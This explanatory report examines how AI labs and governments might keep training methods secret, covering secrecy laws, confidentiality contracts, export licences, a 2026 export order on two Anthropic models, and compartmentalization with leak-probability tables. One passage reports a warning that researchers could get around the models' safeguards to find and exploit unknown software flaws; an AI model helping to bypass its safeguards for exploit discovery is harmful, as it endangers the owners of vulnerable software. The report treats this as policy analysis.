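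The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to privately funded work. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can inspect the application, and if they decide publishing it would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep it secret. The order lasts for a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it can face up to two years in prison. Inventors can seek compensation for losses the order causes. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order for an encryption device he had invented at a university. The government withdrew it within months, after he and the university protested.

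This law would not cover most algorithmic secrets because it applies only when someone files a patent application, and labs generally keep a secret by not filing one. A lab's data mixture or its list of failed experiments would probably not qualify for a patent anyway. Congress could extend the law to unpatented methods, but labs would then have to report their discoveries to the government so that officials could decide which ones to restrict.

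### A law that makes AI methods secret from the start

The broadest model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It restricts "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has released the data. Nuclear weapons designs are therefore "born secret", even if a private citizen works them out. James Goodale, a media lawyer, pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or taken it from official files.

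The government tested this theory in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), when it sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. Judge Warren blocked the article. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys". A lab's record of failed experiments is similarly valuable to a rival because it shows which approaches don't work.

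American courts strongly disfavour orders that stop publication in advance, and Warren believed his was the first of its kind. He reasoned that a later court could correct the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war. This argument would be much harder to make about a technique that halves the cost of training a chatbot. The government would have a better case for a method that clearly helped people build weapons, though it would still need to persuade a judge that the method's secrecy was the main obstacle to building them.

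The order failed in practice within months. Physicists at a government laboratory sent a senator a letter identifying published sources that revealed the bomb's secret, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. After another newspaper published a different letter containing the secret, the government gave up its case. An appeals court cancelled Warren's order, and the magazine printed the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether the law could constitutionally silence someone who had worked out a secret independently.

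Such a law would be harder to design for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. A ban on disclosing "all data" about how to train advanced models would cover textbooks and much published research. A narrower law would need a list of protected techniques, and officials would have to learn labs' secrets to keep it current. The list would also be a valuable target for spies.

Congress could avoid some of the free-speech problem by binding only people who had agreed to secrecy before learning a listed technique. Such a researcher would look more like Snepp, who had accepted a position of trust, than like Morland, who had promised nothing. But anyone who discovered the technique independently could still publish it. When several labs are close to the same idea, as they were with reasoning models, silencing one lab's former staff may gain very little time.

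### Private agreements in California

Labs can make staff promise secrecy without a new law. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a lab can bind its employees to keep unclassified information secret even when a government agency could not. California's limit on these agreements comes from its ban on noncompetes.

Richard Brown's employment contract with TGS Management, a quantitative trading firm, defined confidential information to include anything "used or usable in" a business that covered securities trading and research in general. An arbitrator awarded the firm more than $2 million, but a state appeals court threw out the award in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Quant Firm Employee's Noncompete Suit Revived in California* (2020). *California Court of Appeal Extends the Reach of Section 16600* (2020) explains that the court called the confidentiality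 terms a "de facto noncompete provision" because Brown could not have followed them and still worked in his field.

Brown's case suggests that AI labs in California can't copy the strictest contracts of the trading firms whose secrecy Aschenbrenner admired. A court would have the same reason to reject a lab's clause banning former staff from using anything "usable in training language models".

California courts still enforce narrower agreements. *The (Less-Than-Golden) State of Confidentiality Provisions in California*, by the employment lawyers Hecht and Koorn, describes how judges have disagreed since Brown's case about how narrow the agreements must be. In March 2025 a federal court in San Diego ruled that an employer could not stop former staff from using confidential information that was not a trade secret. A month later, another federal court in the state upheld a broad confidentiality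 clause because it did not prevent the employee from competing.

Hecht and Koorn advise employers to say specifically what information is confidential. A lab could name the data mixture for a particular model, or the results of certain failed experiments. It would have to update the descriptions often, and the descriptions might reveal something useful. It would also struggle to describe a researcher's judgement about when a troubled training run will recover. Stevens quoted a British ruling from 1916 that let employees take their skill with them but not their employer's secrets.

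### Advice inside a new employer

A lifelong duty, if people obeyed it, would help most when a researcher joins a company that does not vet. In the earlier example, five of the 50 vetted people who know a secret move to rivals and each tell 20 unvetted colleagues, which raises the chance of a betrayal from 4% to 21%. A rule like SF-312's would forbid the five from telling anyone the secret without authorisation. If all of them obeyed, the risk would stay at 4%. If one ignored the rule and told 20 colleagues, the risk would rise to about 8%, and if three did, to about 15%.

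Even an honest researcher would find the duty hard to follow. If she recognises a colleague's planned experiment as one that failed at her old lab, she has to break her promise or let him waste a month. She also may not remember where she learned that the idea was bad. If she stays silent whenever a secret is relevant, she can't do much of the job, and the duty begins to work like a noncompete.

Prepublication review would not solve this problem. The CIA's rule covers written and spoken presentations intended for the public, not advice to a colleague. To review that advice, someone would have to know both the old lab's secrets and the new lab's plans. Neither lab would trust the other with its information, and a government reviewer could hardly approve each conversation in time for the advice to be useful.

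Taking the profits would also be harder than in Snepp's case. A court can count a book's royalties, but it would have trouble deciding how much of a researcher's salary came from revealing a secret. The Supreme Court preferred taking profits to awarding damages partly because a trial might have forced the government to disclose more secrets. An AI lab would face the same risk if it had to explain its technique to prove that a former employee had given it away.

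Secrecy duties could still help keep secrets out of papers, talks and released code, which reach foreign rivals as well as the new employer. A criminal penalty could also give a loyal researcher a good reason not to answer if a new manager asks how her old lab trained its models. For many secrets, though, a two-year promise would be enough. A longer term would make sense mainly for data recipes and the few other secrets that stay valuable for years.

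### Whistleblowers

Secrecy agreements can also silence employees who think their company is doing something dangerous. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although he expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

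OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It removed the terms and released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return. That July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. The promise not to criticise OpenAI did nothing to protect a training recipe, but it shows how a company can use exit paperwork to protect its reputation as well as its secrets.

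Government reviewers may also be tempted to suppress criticism. Goodman believed that all the CIA's changes to his book were meant to spare the agency embarrassment, and Fallon made a similar allegation about the cuts to his. The court did not decide whether they were right. A lab that reviewed its former researchers' writing would have an even more obvious conflict of interest, because criticism could drive away customers.

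People who favour lifelong duties can reply that the law can make exceptions for reporting wrongdoing. SF-312 preserves employees' rights to report wrongdoing to Congress and to inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies from within. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, goes further. It bars developers from using contracts to stop some staff from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to state or federal authorities, even if the company has broken no law.

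These exceptions have gaps. The trade secrets act does not protect a warning about something dangerous but legal. SB 53's protection against such contracts covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so a researcher who noticed a danger while working on training data might not qualify. Neither law gives someone a general right to disclose a trade secret to a newspaper if officials ignore a warning.

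A new secrecy law could close some of these gaps by protecting anyone who reported a serious danger to an authorised official, without requiring prior review of the report. The employee could then explain the technique behind the danger without revealing it to rivals. For public criticism, the law could require review by an independent reviewer before publication. The reviewer could cut only listed techniques, and the text would count as approved if the reviewer did not respond within 30 days. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they would depend on officials who understood AI and were willing to act against a company the government might want to protect.

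### China's limits on travel

A government that doesn't trust people to keep secrecy promises can restrict their travel instead. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how many people were affected or how strictly the limits were enforced.

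Such restrictions make it harder for a foreign company to hire a researcher or question her at a conference, but they do not stop her from talking on a video call. They also do not protect methods her employer has already published, such as those DeepSeek published for R1.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe travel limits that a lab would apply to its own staff. The American government has occasionally gone further against individuals. In Haig v. Agee (1981), the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. Applying that power to researchers who had done nothing wrong would be a much larger step, closer to the limits on leaving that Aschenbrenner wanted. It still wouldn't stop a researcher from moving from one San Francisco lab to another.

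## Can export licences control what foreign researchers learn?

American export law can limit what a foreign researcher learns at work, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department could require her lab to get a licence before anyone explained a training method to her. It does not seem to have done this for training methods so far, and even if it did, citizens and permanent residents could still learn the same method without a licence.

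### When a conversation is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of civilian technology with possible military uses. Its rules cover shipments abroad and deemed exports, in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The main definitions are in the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

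A person can release technology either by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, such as a document or a screen, or by telling them about it in speech or writing. Explaining a controlled technique to them over lunch therefore counts as an export. Giving someone a password requires the same permission as an export if the giver knows it will reveal controlled technology.

Export licensing rules apply to conversation more directly than most other legal tools. The duty falls on the person who shares the technology, so an American engineer breaks the law if she explains a controlled technique to a Chinese colleague who lacks the required licence. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for stealing a trade secret.

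The regulations exclude anything already published, including talks at open conferences and code that anyone can download. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict. University laboratories can often rely on this second exclusion, but an AI lab can't use it to cover an algorithmic secret, because it ends once a company decides to keep its results secret.

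If the government controlled a training method, a lab could usually avoid the rules by publishing it. The lab might need a licence to explain the method to a Chinese employee but not to post it online. The rules therefore help to protect a secret only while the lab wants to keep it.

### Who counts as foreign

Tourists, students and people on work visas count as foreign persons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exceptions are American citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), and protected persons such as refugees and people granted asylum. The definition of a protected person comes from the part of immigration law that forbids some kinds of discrimination in hiring. In effect, the rule treats these exempt groups as belonging to the United States, so telling them something does not count as sending it to another country.

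For everyone else, the licence requirement depends on where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Suppose an engineer grew up in China, became a Canadian citizen and now works in San Francisco on a visa. Her lab would need a licence to share technology with her only if exporting it to Canada required one, even if her family still lives in Shanghai.

The State Department's rules on weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the recipient has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. A release to the same engineer would count as an export to both Canada and China.

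### Which AI know-how is on the list

A technology can fall under the export regulations without needing a licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items with specific restrictions, and most other items fall into a catch-all category, EAR99, which companies can usually share without a licence. The list has entries for technology connected with advanced chips and computers, but it does not appear to have one for methods of training language models. A lab can therefore normally teach its training methods to Chinese employees without a licence.

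The government has come closest with a control on model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list, defined partly by whether they took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Trump administration then decided not to enforce the rule, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. But in August 2026 the regulations still included at least part of the rule's text, a provision covering weights that foreign developers produce with certain American-controlled chips.

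Controlling the export of model weights does little to keep training methods secret. If the government had enforced the 2025 rule, a lab could have needed a licence to send a model abroad even though its foreign staff were free to discuss how to build the next one.

Commerce could add training methods to the list, but it would have to describe them in public. Rivals might learn what to try from a precise entry, such as one naming a particular way of filtering data. A broad entry covering all unpublished methods for training models with more than 10²⁶ operations would reveal little, but it would include almost everything that researchers at a leading lab discuss. The lab would then need to consider a licence for nearly every foreign researcher it employs.

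### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Commerce can also bypass the list by informing a company by letter that it needs a licence. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic such a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had just released. Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

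Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

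Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Public reports traced the order to an American company, which had warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

The order then came apart in stages:

- **18 June.** Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal basis. They also asked whether models that remained on sale, or that anyone could download, had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).
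- **26 June.** Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- **30 June.** He withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, 18 days after imposing them.

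The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users. But BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

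Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The episode is a poor example of how to protect algorithmic secrets, because the letter covered use of the models, not knowledge of how Anthropic made them. A foreign researcher who had helped to train Fable 5 could lose access to it and still know how it was trained. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that colleagues needed a licence to keep discussing those methods with her.

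Officials also don't seem to have assessed anyone individually. They excluded all of Anthropic's foreign staff on 12 June and readmitted all of them to Mythos 5 two weeks later, so neither decision would have revealed a spy among them.

### Getting a licence for one employee

Suppose Commerce did put a data recipe on the list, and a lab wanted to hire a Chinese researcher to work on it. For several kinds of work visa, the lab would have to state in the application whether the job will require a licence to release controlled technology to her, according to *Deemed Export*, by the research organisation New Mexico Consortium. If so, the lab would have to keep the technology from her until the licence arrived.

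The lab would then apply to BIS, describing the recipe, her background, her job and its plan for limiting what she saw. BIS could consult the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under a 1995 executive order, the government is supposed to decide or send the case to the president within 90 days, though some delays don't count towards the limit. Getting a licence could therefore take about as long as a background investigation.

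Officials could approve the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. They would learn something about the researcher, so the process could involve a little vetting. But they would also judge how sensitive the technology was and what China might do with it, so they might refuse a licence for someone they had no reason to distrust.

An approved licence would cover only the technology it named. To keep the researcher away from other controlled technology, the lab would need a technology control plan, written rules on who may see what. A typical plan lists the controlled material, names the people who may use it, and describes the locks, badges and computer permissions that keep others out. The lab briefs the researcher's colleagues, and she signs a statement that she understands the limits.

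In an AI lab, such a plan might let her work on the code that runs finished models but not on training data. The lab would put the data recipe in a restricted folder, close the data team's chat channel to her and tell the team what not to discuss around her. These precautions are sensible for any secret, but they would fail if someone pasted the recipe into a general channel, as in the RAND team's example, or if a colleague misjudged what she was allowed to know.

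A lab could manage one plan like this, but with hundreds of foreign researchers, each with a different list of permitted subjects, it would struggle to hold an ordinary meeting. It might find it easier to leave all of them out.

### Screening by contacts instead of passports

Some export rules are not based on nationality alone. Under section 126.18 of ITAR, a foreign company that receives American defence technology can share it with an employee from a third country without separate American approval if the company's own government has given the employee a security clearance. Otherwise, the company can screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have them sign a nondisclosure agreement.

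BIS has a similar test for civilian technology. It considers the travel, personal contacts and business ties that Khawam and Schnabel propose labs review, as well as a home in a restricted country, continued allegiance to that country, and other behaviour that suggests a risk.

Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone under this test. But if an employee has such contacts, the company must presume that she might pass the technology on, unless BIS decides otherwise. It must also keep its screening records for at least five years and show them to BIS on request. Foreign spies would be interested in those records for the same reason they were interested in the background files stolen from the US government in 2015.

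The test covers only releases by organisations outside the United States. If the data recipe were on the list, a London company with permission to hold it could screen a Chinese engineer and then tell him about it. A San Francisco lab would need a licence to tell the same engineer, however few ties he had to China.

Khawam and Schnabel's proposal in Just Security would apply much the same test to American labs, with the same risk of flagging people for ordinary family visits. Taken literally, "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals includes lunch with a Chinese teammate, so a lab would have to decide which contacts to ignore.

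### Three engineers on one team

Suppose again that the government requires a licence to export a lab's data recipe to China, and that three of the lab's engineers work together in San Francisco. One is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, one was born in China and has a green card, and one is an American citizen.

| What happens | Engineer on a work visa | Permanent resident | US citizen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
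| Their manager explains the recipe to them | Licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| They explain it to an American at a rival lab | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| They explain it to a Chinese citizen on a work visa at a rival lab | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| They explain it to a company in Shanghai | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

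The law treats the three differently only when they learn the recipe. After that, they all need permission to tell a Chinese company but not an American rival. The rule would not slow the spread of know-how among Americans in Silicon Valley, though trade secret law would still apply.

The distinction may have little to do with who is trustworthy. The engineer on a visa might have left China as a child and have no family there. The permanent resident might own a business in Shanghai, and the American might be deep in debt. Only the engineer on a visa would need a licence. If she got a green card, the lab could tell her everything the next day, even though her loyalties and relatives hadn't changed.

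Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, has been a permanent resident since 2020, according to the FBI's complaint as reported in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026). The deemed export rule does not cover permanent residents, so it stopped applying to him about five years before OpenAI hired him in 2025. A ban on foreign staff that defined foreigners the same way would not have kept him out either.

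The contact test might not have caught him even if it had applied. It covers ties to countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, and Saudi Arabia is not under such an embargo.

### How well status works as a screen

We can compare the rule with vetting by returning to the earlier example of 2,000 researchers, four of whom would betray a secret. The background check in that example caught 60% of betrayers and wrongly flagged 5% of loyal researchers. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 are on visas. The lab could withhold all secrets from those 600, or it could run the background check on only them.

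The result depends on whether people on visas are more likely to betray a secret. Nobody knows, so the table tries two assumptions:

| Policy | Betrayers kept from the secret | Loyal researchers kept from it | People checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check all 2,000 | 2.4 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Refuse everyone on a visa, if they are no more likely to betray | 1.2 | 599 | None |
| Refuse everyone on a visa, if they are three times as likely | 2.3 | 598 | None |
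| Check only people on visas, if they are no more likely | 0.7 | 30 | 600 |
| Check only people on visas, if they are three times as likely | 1.4 | 30 | 600 |

Under either assumption, refusing everyone on a visa is worse than checking the whole staff. It stops slightly fewer betrayers, even if people on visas are three times as dangerous, and it excludes about six times as many loyal researchers.

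Checking only researchers on visas is easier to defend. If they really are three times as likely as their colleagues to betray a secret, checking them finds almost twice as many betrayers per check as checking the whole staff. A licence system that examined each person carefully might achieve this. But it would miss most of the betrayers, because it would never check the other 1,400 researchers. If visa status were unrelated to risk, the system would find no more betrayers per check than checking 600 researchers chosen at random.

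People on visas may face more pressure through relatives abroad, but many permanent residents and citizens have such relatives too. All 209 spies in Herbig's study were Americans. The deemed export rule would not have required a licence to share secrets with any of them who were US citizens.

### What a listing could do after the secret is out

Export controls might be more useful for punishing disclosure than for choosing whom to trust. If a training recipe were controlled, everyone who knew it would need a licence to send it to China, including American citizens who had never signed anything. This requirement would last as long as the recipe stayed controlled and unpublished. Unlike a lifelong secrecy agreement, it would let researchers discuss the recipe with American colleagues after changing jobs.

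It could also make some prosecutions easier. Linwei Ding was not convicted of economic espionage because the judge found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government. In an export case, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knowingly broke the law by sending controlled technology abroad or releasing it to a foreign person, but not that the defendant meant to benefit a foreign government.

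Prosecutors would still need evidence that a researcher had disclosed the secret, and American courts would have little power over one who moved back to Beijing before disclosing it.

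## Can the circle of people who know be made small enough to vet?

Vetting, secrecy agreements and export licences are all meant to control people who know a secret. A lab can also use compartmentalization, telling each person only what they need for their work. This could shrink the group a lab has to vet from hundreds to dozens, but the group grows again as people change jobs.

### How RAND would divide a lab's secrets

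Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the "central organizing principle" of their plan for protecting algorithmic secrets. A lab can't lock up its ideas as it can its weights, but it can divide the ideas up so that fewer people know a complete method and fewer laptops, chat channels and documents contain one.

The RAND team shows how this works with its example of the researcher who asked how a training recipe depends on data and got the whole recipe in a chat channel. The table shows what would happen at each of RAND's five levels:

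| Level | How the lab separates its secrets | What a hacker gets by taking over her account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | It doesn't. Anyone who can log in can open any team's files | Every team's secrets |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Her own team's work and a summary of how the recipe depends on data |
| 3 | Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own nondisclosure agreement, and software monitors transfers between compartments | The same, but requests to many compartments set off an alert |
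| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two people must approve a transfer | The same, but the lab can trace a leaked copy to her |
| 5 | The most sensitive compartments share no staff, buildings, networks or suppliers | The same, with no digital route to the recipe |

Level 2 relies only on managers' judgement. At level 5, a researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. When she has a question, it goes through administrators who may not see technical details. Two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it to her building on a removable drive. Getting an answer once took a minute in a chat channel, and now it takes the time of about half a dozen people.

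Even the summary may be worth stealing. If it reveals that the recipe works best with a certain mixture of data, a rival might learn more from that fact than from the rest of the recipe.

### The chance that somebody leaks

A simple model can compare telling fewer people with vetting them. Suppose that everyone who knows a secret has the same chance, *r*, of leaking it to a hostile outsider in any year, and that leaks are independent of one another. If *n* people know the secret for *t* years, the chance of at least one leak is

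1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿᵗ.

The table sets *t* at five years and assumes that *r* is 0.1% and that vetting halves it. The last column adds people who leave the lab but still remember the secret.

| Policy | Chance of a leak if everyone stays | Chance if 15% leave each year and the lab replaces them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 people know, no vetting | 92% | 97% |
| 500 people know, with vetting | 71% | 82% |
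| 50 people know, no vetting | 22% | 29% |
| 50 people know, with vetting | 12% | 16% |

Halving the number of people who know a secret prevents as many leaks as vetting that halves the leak rate. To match a cut from 500 people to 50, vetting would have to prevent nine out of ten leaks, but the screen in the earlier example caught only 60% of betrayers.

But each investigation helps more when fewer people know the secret. If 500 people know it, vetting them all lowers the chance of a leak by about 20 percentage points. If 50 people know it, vetting them all lowers the chance by 10 points for a tenth of the price, so each investigation lowers it about five times as much. If 2,000 people knew it, vetting them all would only lower the chance from almost 100% to 99%.

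People who leave can undo much of the benefit of a small circle. With turnover of 15% a year, about 88 people would know the secret after five years instead of 50. If each person who left told 20 new colleagues, as in the earlier example of moves to rivals, more than 800 people would know, and the chance of a leak over the five years would be about 89%. This is pessimistic, since some of those who left would retire or keep quiet, but it still suggests that a lab with a small circle should spend heavily on persuading its members to stay.

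The table covers a single secret, and a lab has many. Suppose a lab has ten secrets and divides 500 people into ten groups of 50, each of which knows a different one. The chance that somebody leaks something is still 92%, because 500 people still know something worth leaking. However, each leak now reveals one secret instead of all ten. On average the lab loses about two of its secrets over five years, and the chance of losing all ten is less than one in a million. Splitting up the secrets is useful if a rival needs the whole set, but much less so if one of them is as valuable on its own as the Chinchilla result.

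### How many people know now?

Labs do not seem to publish how many of their staff know their most important techniques. One of the few public estimates is in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop. Dean counted people with authorised access to more than a tenth of a company's most important 20 kilobytes of recent secrets (20 kilobytes is about seven pages of text). He estimated that the leading American company had about 1,000 such people and expected about 2,000 through 2026. He forecast a drop to 200 during 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year, as the company automated its research and ended most of its staff's access to the secrets.

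These figures are informed guesses for an imagined company, and Dean based some of his forecasts partly on anonymous polls at security workshops. The figures are consistent with Aschenbrenner's impression that thousands of people across the labs had access.

Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers that the strictest security rules would affect only small groups working directly on the most advanced models. He was talking about model weights, though, and RAND expects the rules for algorithmic secrets to be more disruptive.

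The leak rate is even less certain than the number of people. At the known rate of spying among cleared Americans, a group of 500 would have about a 0.25% chance of producing a leak in five years. The accusations against three engineers on Apple's self-driving car project imply a rate of 0.06% in less than a year, which is closer to the model's, but the engineers were mostly accused of taking files to new jobs. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of people with access were already leaking to a foreign state, rising to 1% in 2026. He based the lower figure roughly on the number of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project.

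On that assumption, a group of 500 would have a 92% chance of containing at least one active spy today, and a group of 50 would have a 22% chance. Dean thought there would probably be a spy or a coerced employee even among 200 closely watched people. A lab that believed him would want both a small circle and careful vetting. If it believed the government's figures instead, it might do neither to catch spies, but it would still have to worry about careless talk.

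### What the model leaves out

People differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose ten of the 500 people account for half of the total risk. If the lab's circle of 50 happened to exclude all ten, the chance of a leak over five years would be 12%, the same as if the lab had vetted a typical group of 50. If the circle included all ten, the chance would be 75%. The circle may well include them, because foreign spies and rival companies have most reason to pursue senior researchers, whom the lab most needs to include.

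The model also assumes that a secret stays valuable for five years. If it is worth stealing for only six months, the chance of a harmful leak is 22% even when 500 people know it and the lab vets nobody, the same as for 50 people over five years. Small circles therefore help a lab most with long-lasting secrets, such as data recipes.

A foreign intelligence service could respond to a smaller circle by putting more effort into targeting each member. If this made each person ten times as likely to leak, the chance of a leak would still be 92% after cutting the circle from 500 to 50. A lab can make this targeting harder by hiding who belongs to the circle, which is one reason for RAND's codewords and for keeping staff at level 5 from knowing who works in other compartments. Extra attention from spies would have less effect on accidental leaks.

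Leaks may also come in clusters, as they allegedly did among former colleagues in the TSMC case. Friendships can cross compartments, so the ten groups in the example may not be as separate as the calculation assumes.

### Restrictions at OpenAI and other companies

OpenAI calls its version of compartmentalization "information tenting". While it was developing the reasoning model o1 under the codename Strawberry, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to a Financial Times report summarised in McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company limited information to people it had formally brought into a project. OpenAI tightened its security further after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

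Some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a manager whose employee needs a single fact must either keep them from doing their job or let them see every secret in the project. RAND's summaries are meant to avoid this, but someone has to write them. McKay reports that OpenAI has since refined its policy.

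The company also divided its online conversations. Gizmodo reports that French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, said staff used separate workspaces on Slack, a messaging service, with several layers of permissions.

OpenAI's code was apparently less restricted. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access to code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain critical details of its models.

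Both accounts could be true, because a company can seal off its best training methods and still let thousands of pages of useful code circulate widely. If employees could not discuss a project in the kitchen but could read about it in the repository, the circle was everyone who could open the repository, and a lab deciding whom to vet has to count them all. Fixing such a system later takes a lot of engineering work. One source told Reuters that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure.

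Less is known about other labs. Meta has a closed building and Anthropic has access controls, but neither fact shows how many people inside know a given method. Google limited who could open its documents, but this did not stop Linwei Ding, who was allowed to see them.

### Research that crosses compartments

The main objection to strict compartments is that researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept this and describe the ban on shared staff at level 5 as particularly challenging for AI research. The Chinchilla result, for example, came from studying model size and the amount of training text together. If one sealed group had designed models and another had chosen the text, they might have taken much longer to find it. Sealed groups can also waste computing power by repeating one another's failed experiments.

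People on the Manhattan Project had the same argument. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, thought scientists would solve problems faster if they could talk freely. The laboratory held a regular colloquium where scientists from different groups discussed the work. Groves disliked this but accepted it.

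The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, and most of them did not know they were helping to build a bomb. Los Alamos was isolated, and the army monitored its communication with the outside world. But the scientists inside, including the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, discussed their work with each other much more openly.

An AI lab could copy this arrangement by letting a few dozen vetted researchers discuss everything relevant to a recipe and telling everyone else very little. This would keep some of the benefits of open discussion, but a single spy in the inner group could take the whole recipe. The lab would also need to choose the right people in advance, which is hard when nobody knows whose idea will matter.

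The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that protecting algorithmic secrets requires sophisticated compartmentalization, but they disagreed about soundproofing and sealed buildings. Some with a background in cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against foreign states. Their agreement on compartmentalization therefore doesn't settle whether a lab should rely only on managers' judgement or go as far as separate buildings.

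### Can safety reviewers see enough?

Secrecy inside a lab can also make its models harder to check for danger. A reviewer may need to know which behaviour the training rewarded and which data the lab used to judge how a model might misbehave. These are among the details a lab most wants to hide. A reviewer who sees only the finished model may not know what to test for.

The conflict became public in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Abdullahi identified them as safety researchers and said the case raised questions about independent testing (*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, 2026). Some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation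 (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

Letting a few safety reviewers into a compartment would add little risk. In the model, adding five reviewers to an unvetted circle of 50 raises the five-year chance of a leak from 22% to 24%. A lab that excluded them to avoid that increase would lose a check on its most powerful models.

Outside reviewers are harder to accommodate. They have less reason to play down a problem, but the lab does not control how their employer stores files or whom it tells. The lab could vet them as it vets its staff, have them work in its secure rooms, and let them take out only their conclusions. It would also have to let them publish conclusions it disliked, or they would not be very independent.

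### AI tools that read across compartments

AI tools can widen a circle without anyone deciding to tell more people. A coding assistant may have broader access to a company's code than any employee who uses it. In the example with ten secrets, suppose all 500 researchers can question an assistant that reads every compartment's files. Each secret could then once again reach all 500, and if it did, the chance that it leaks would rise from 22% to 92%.

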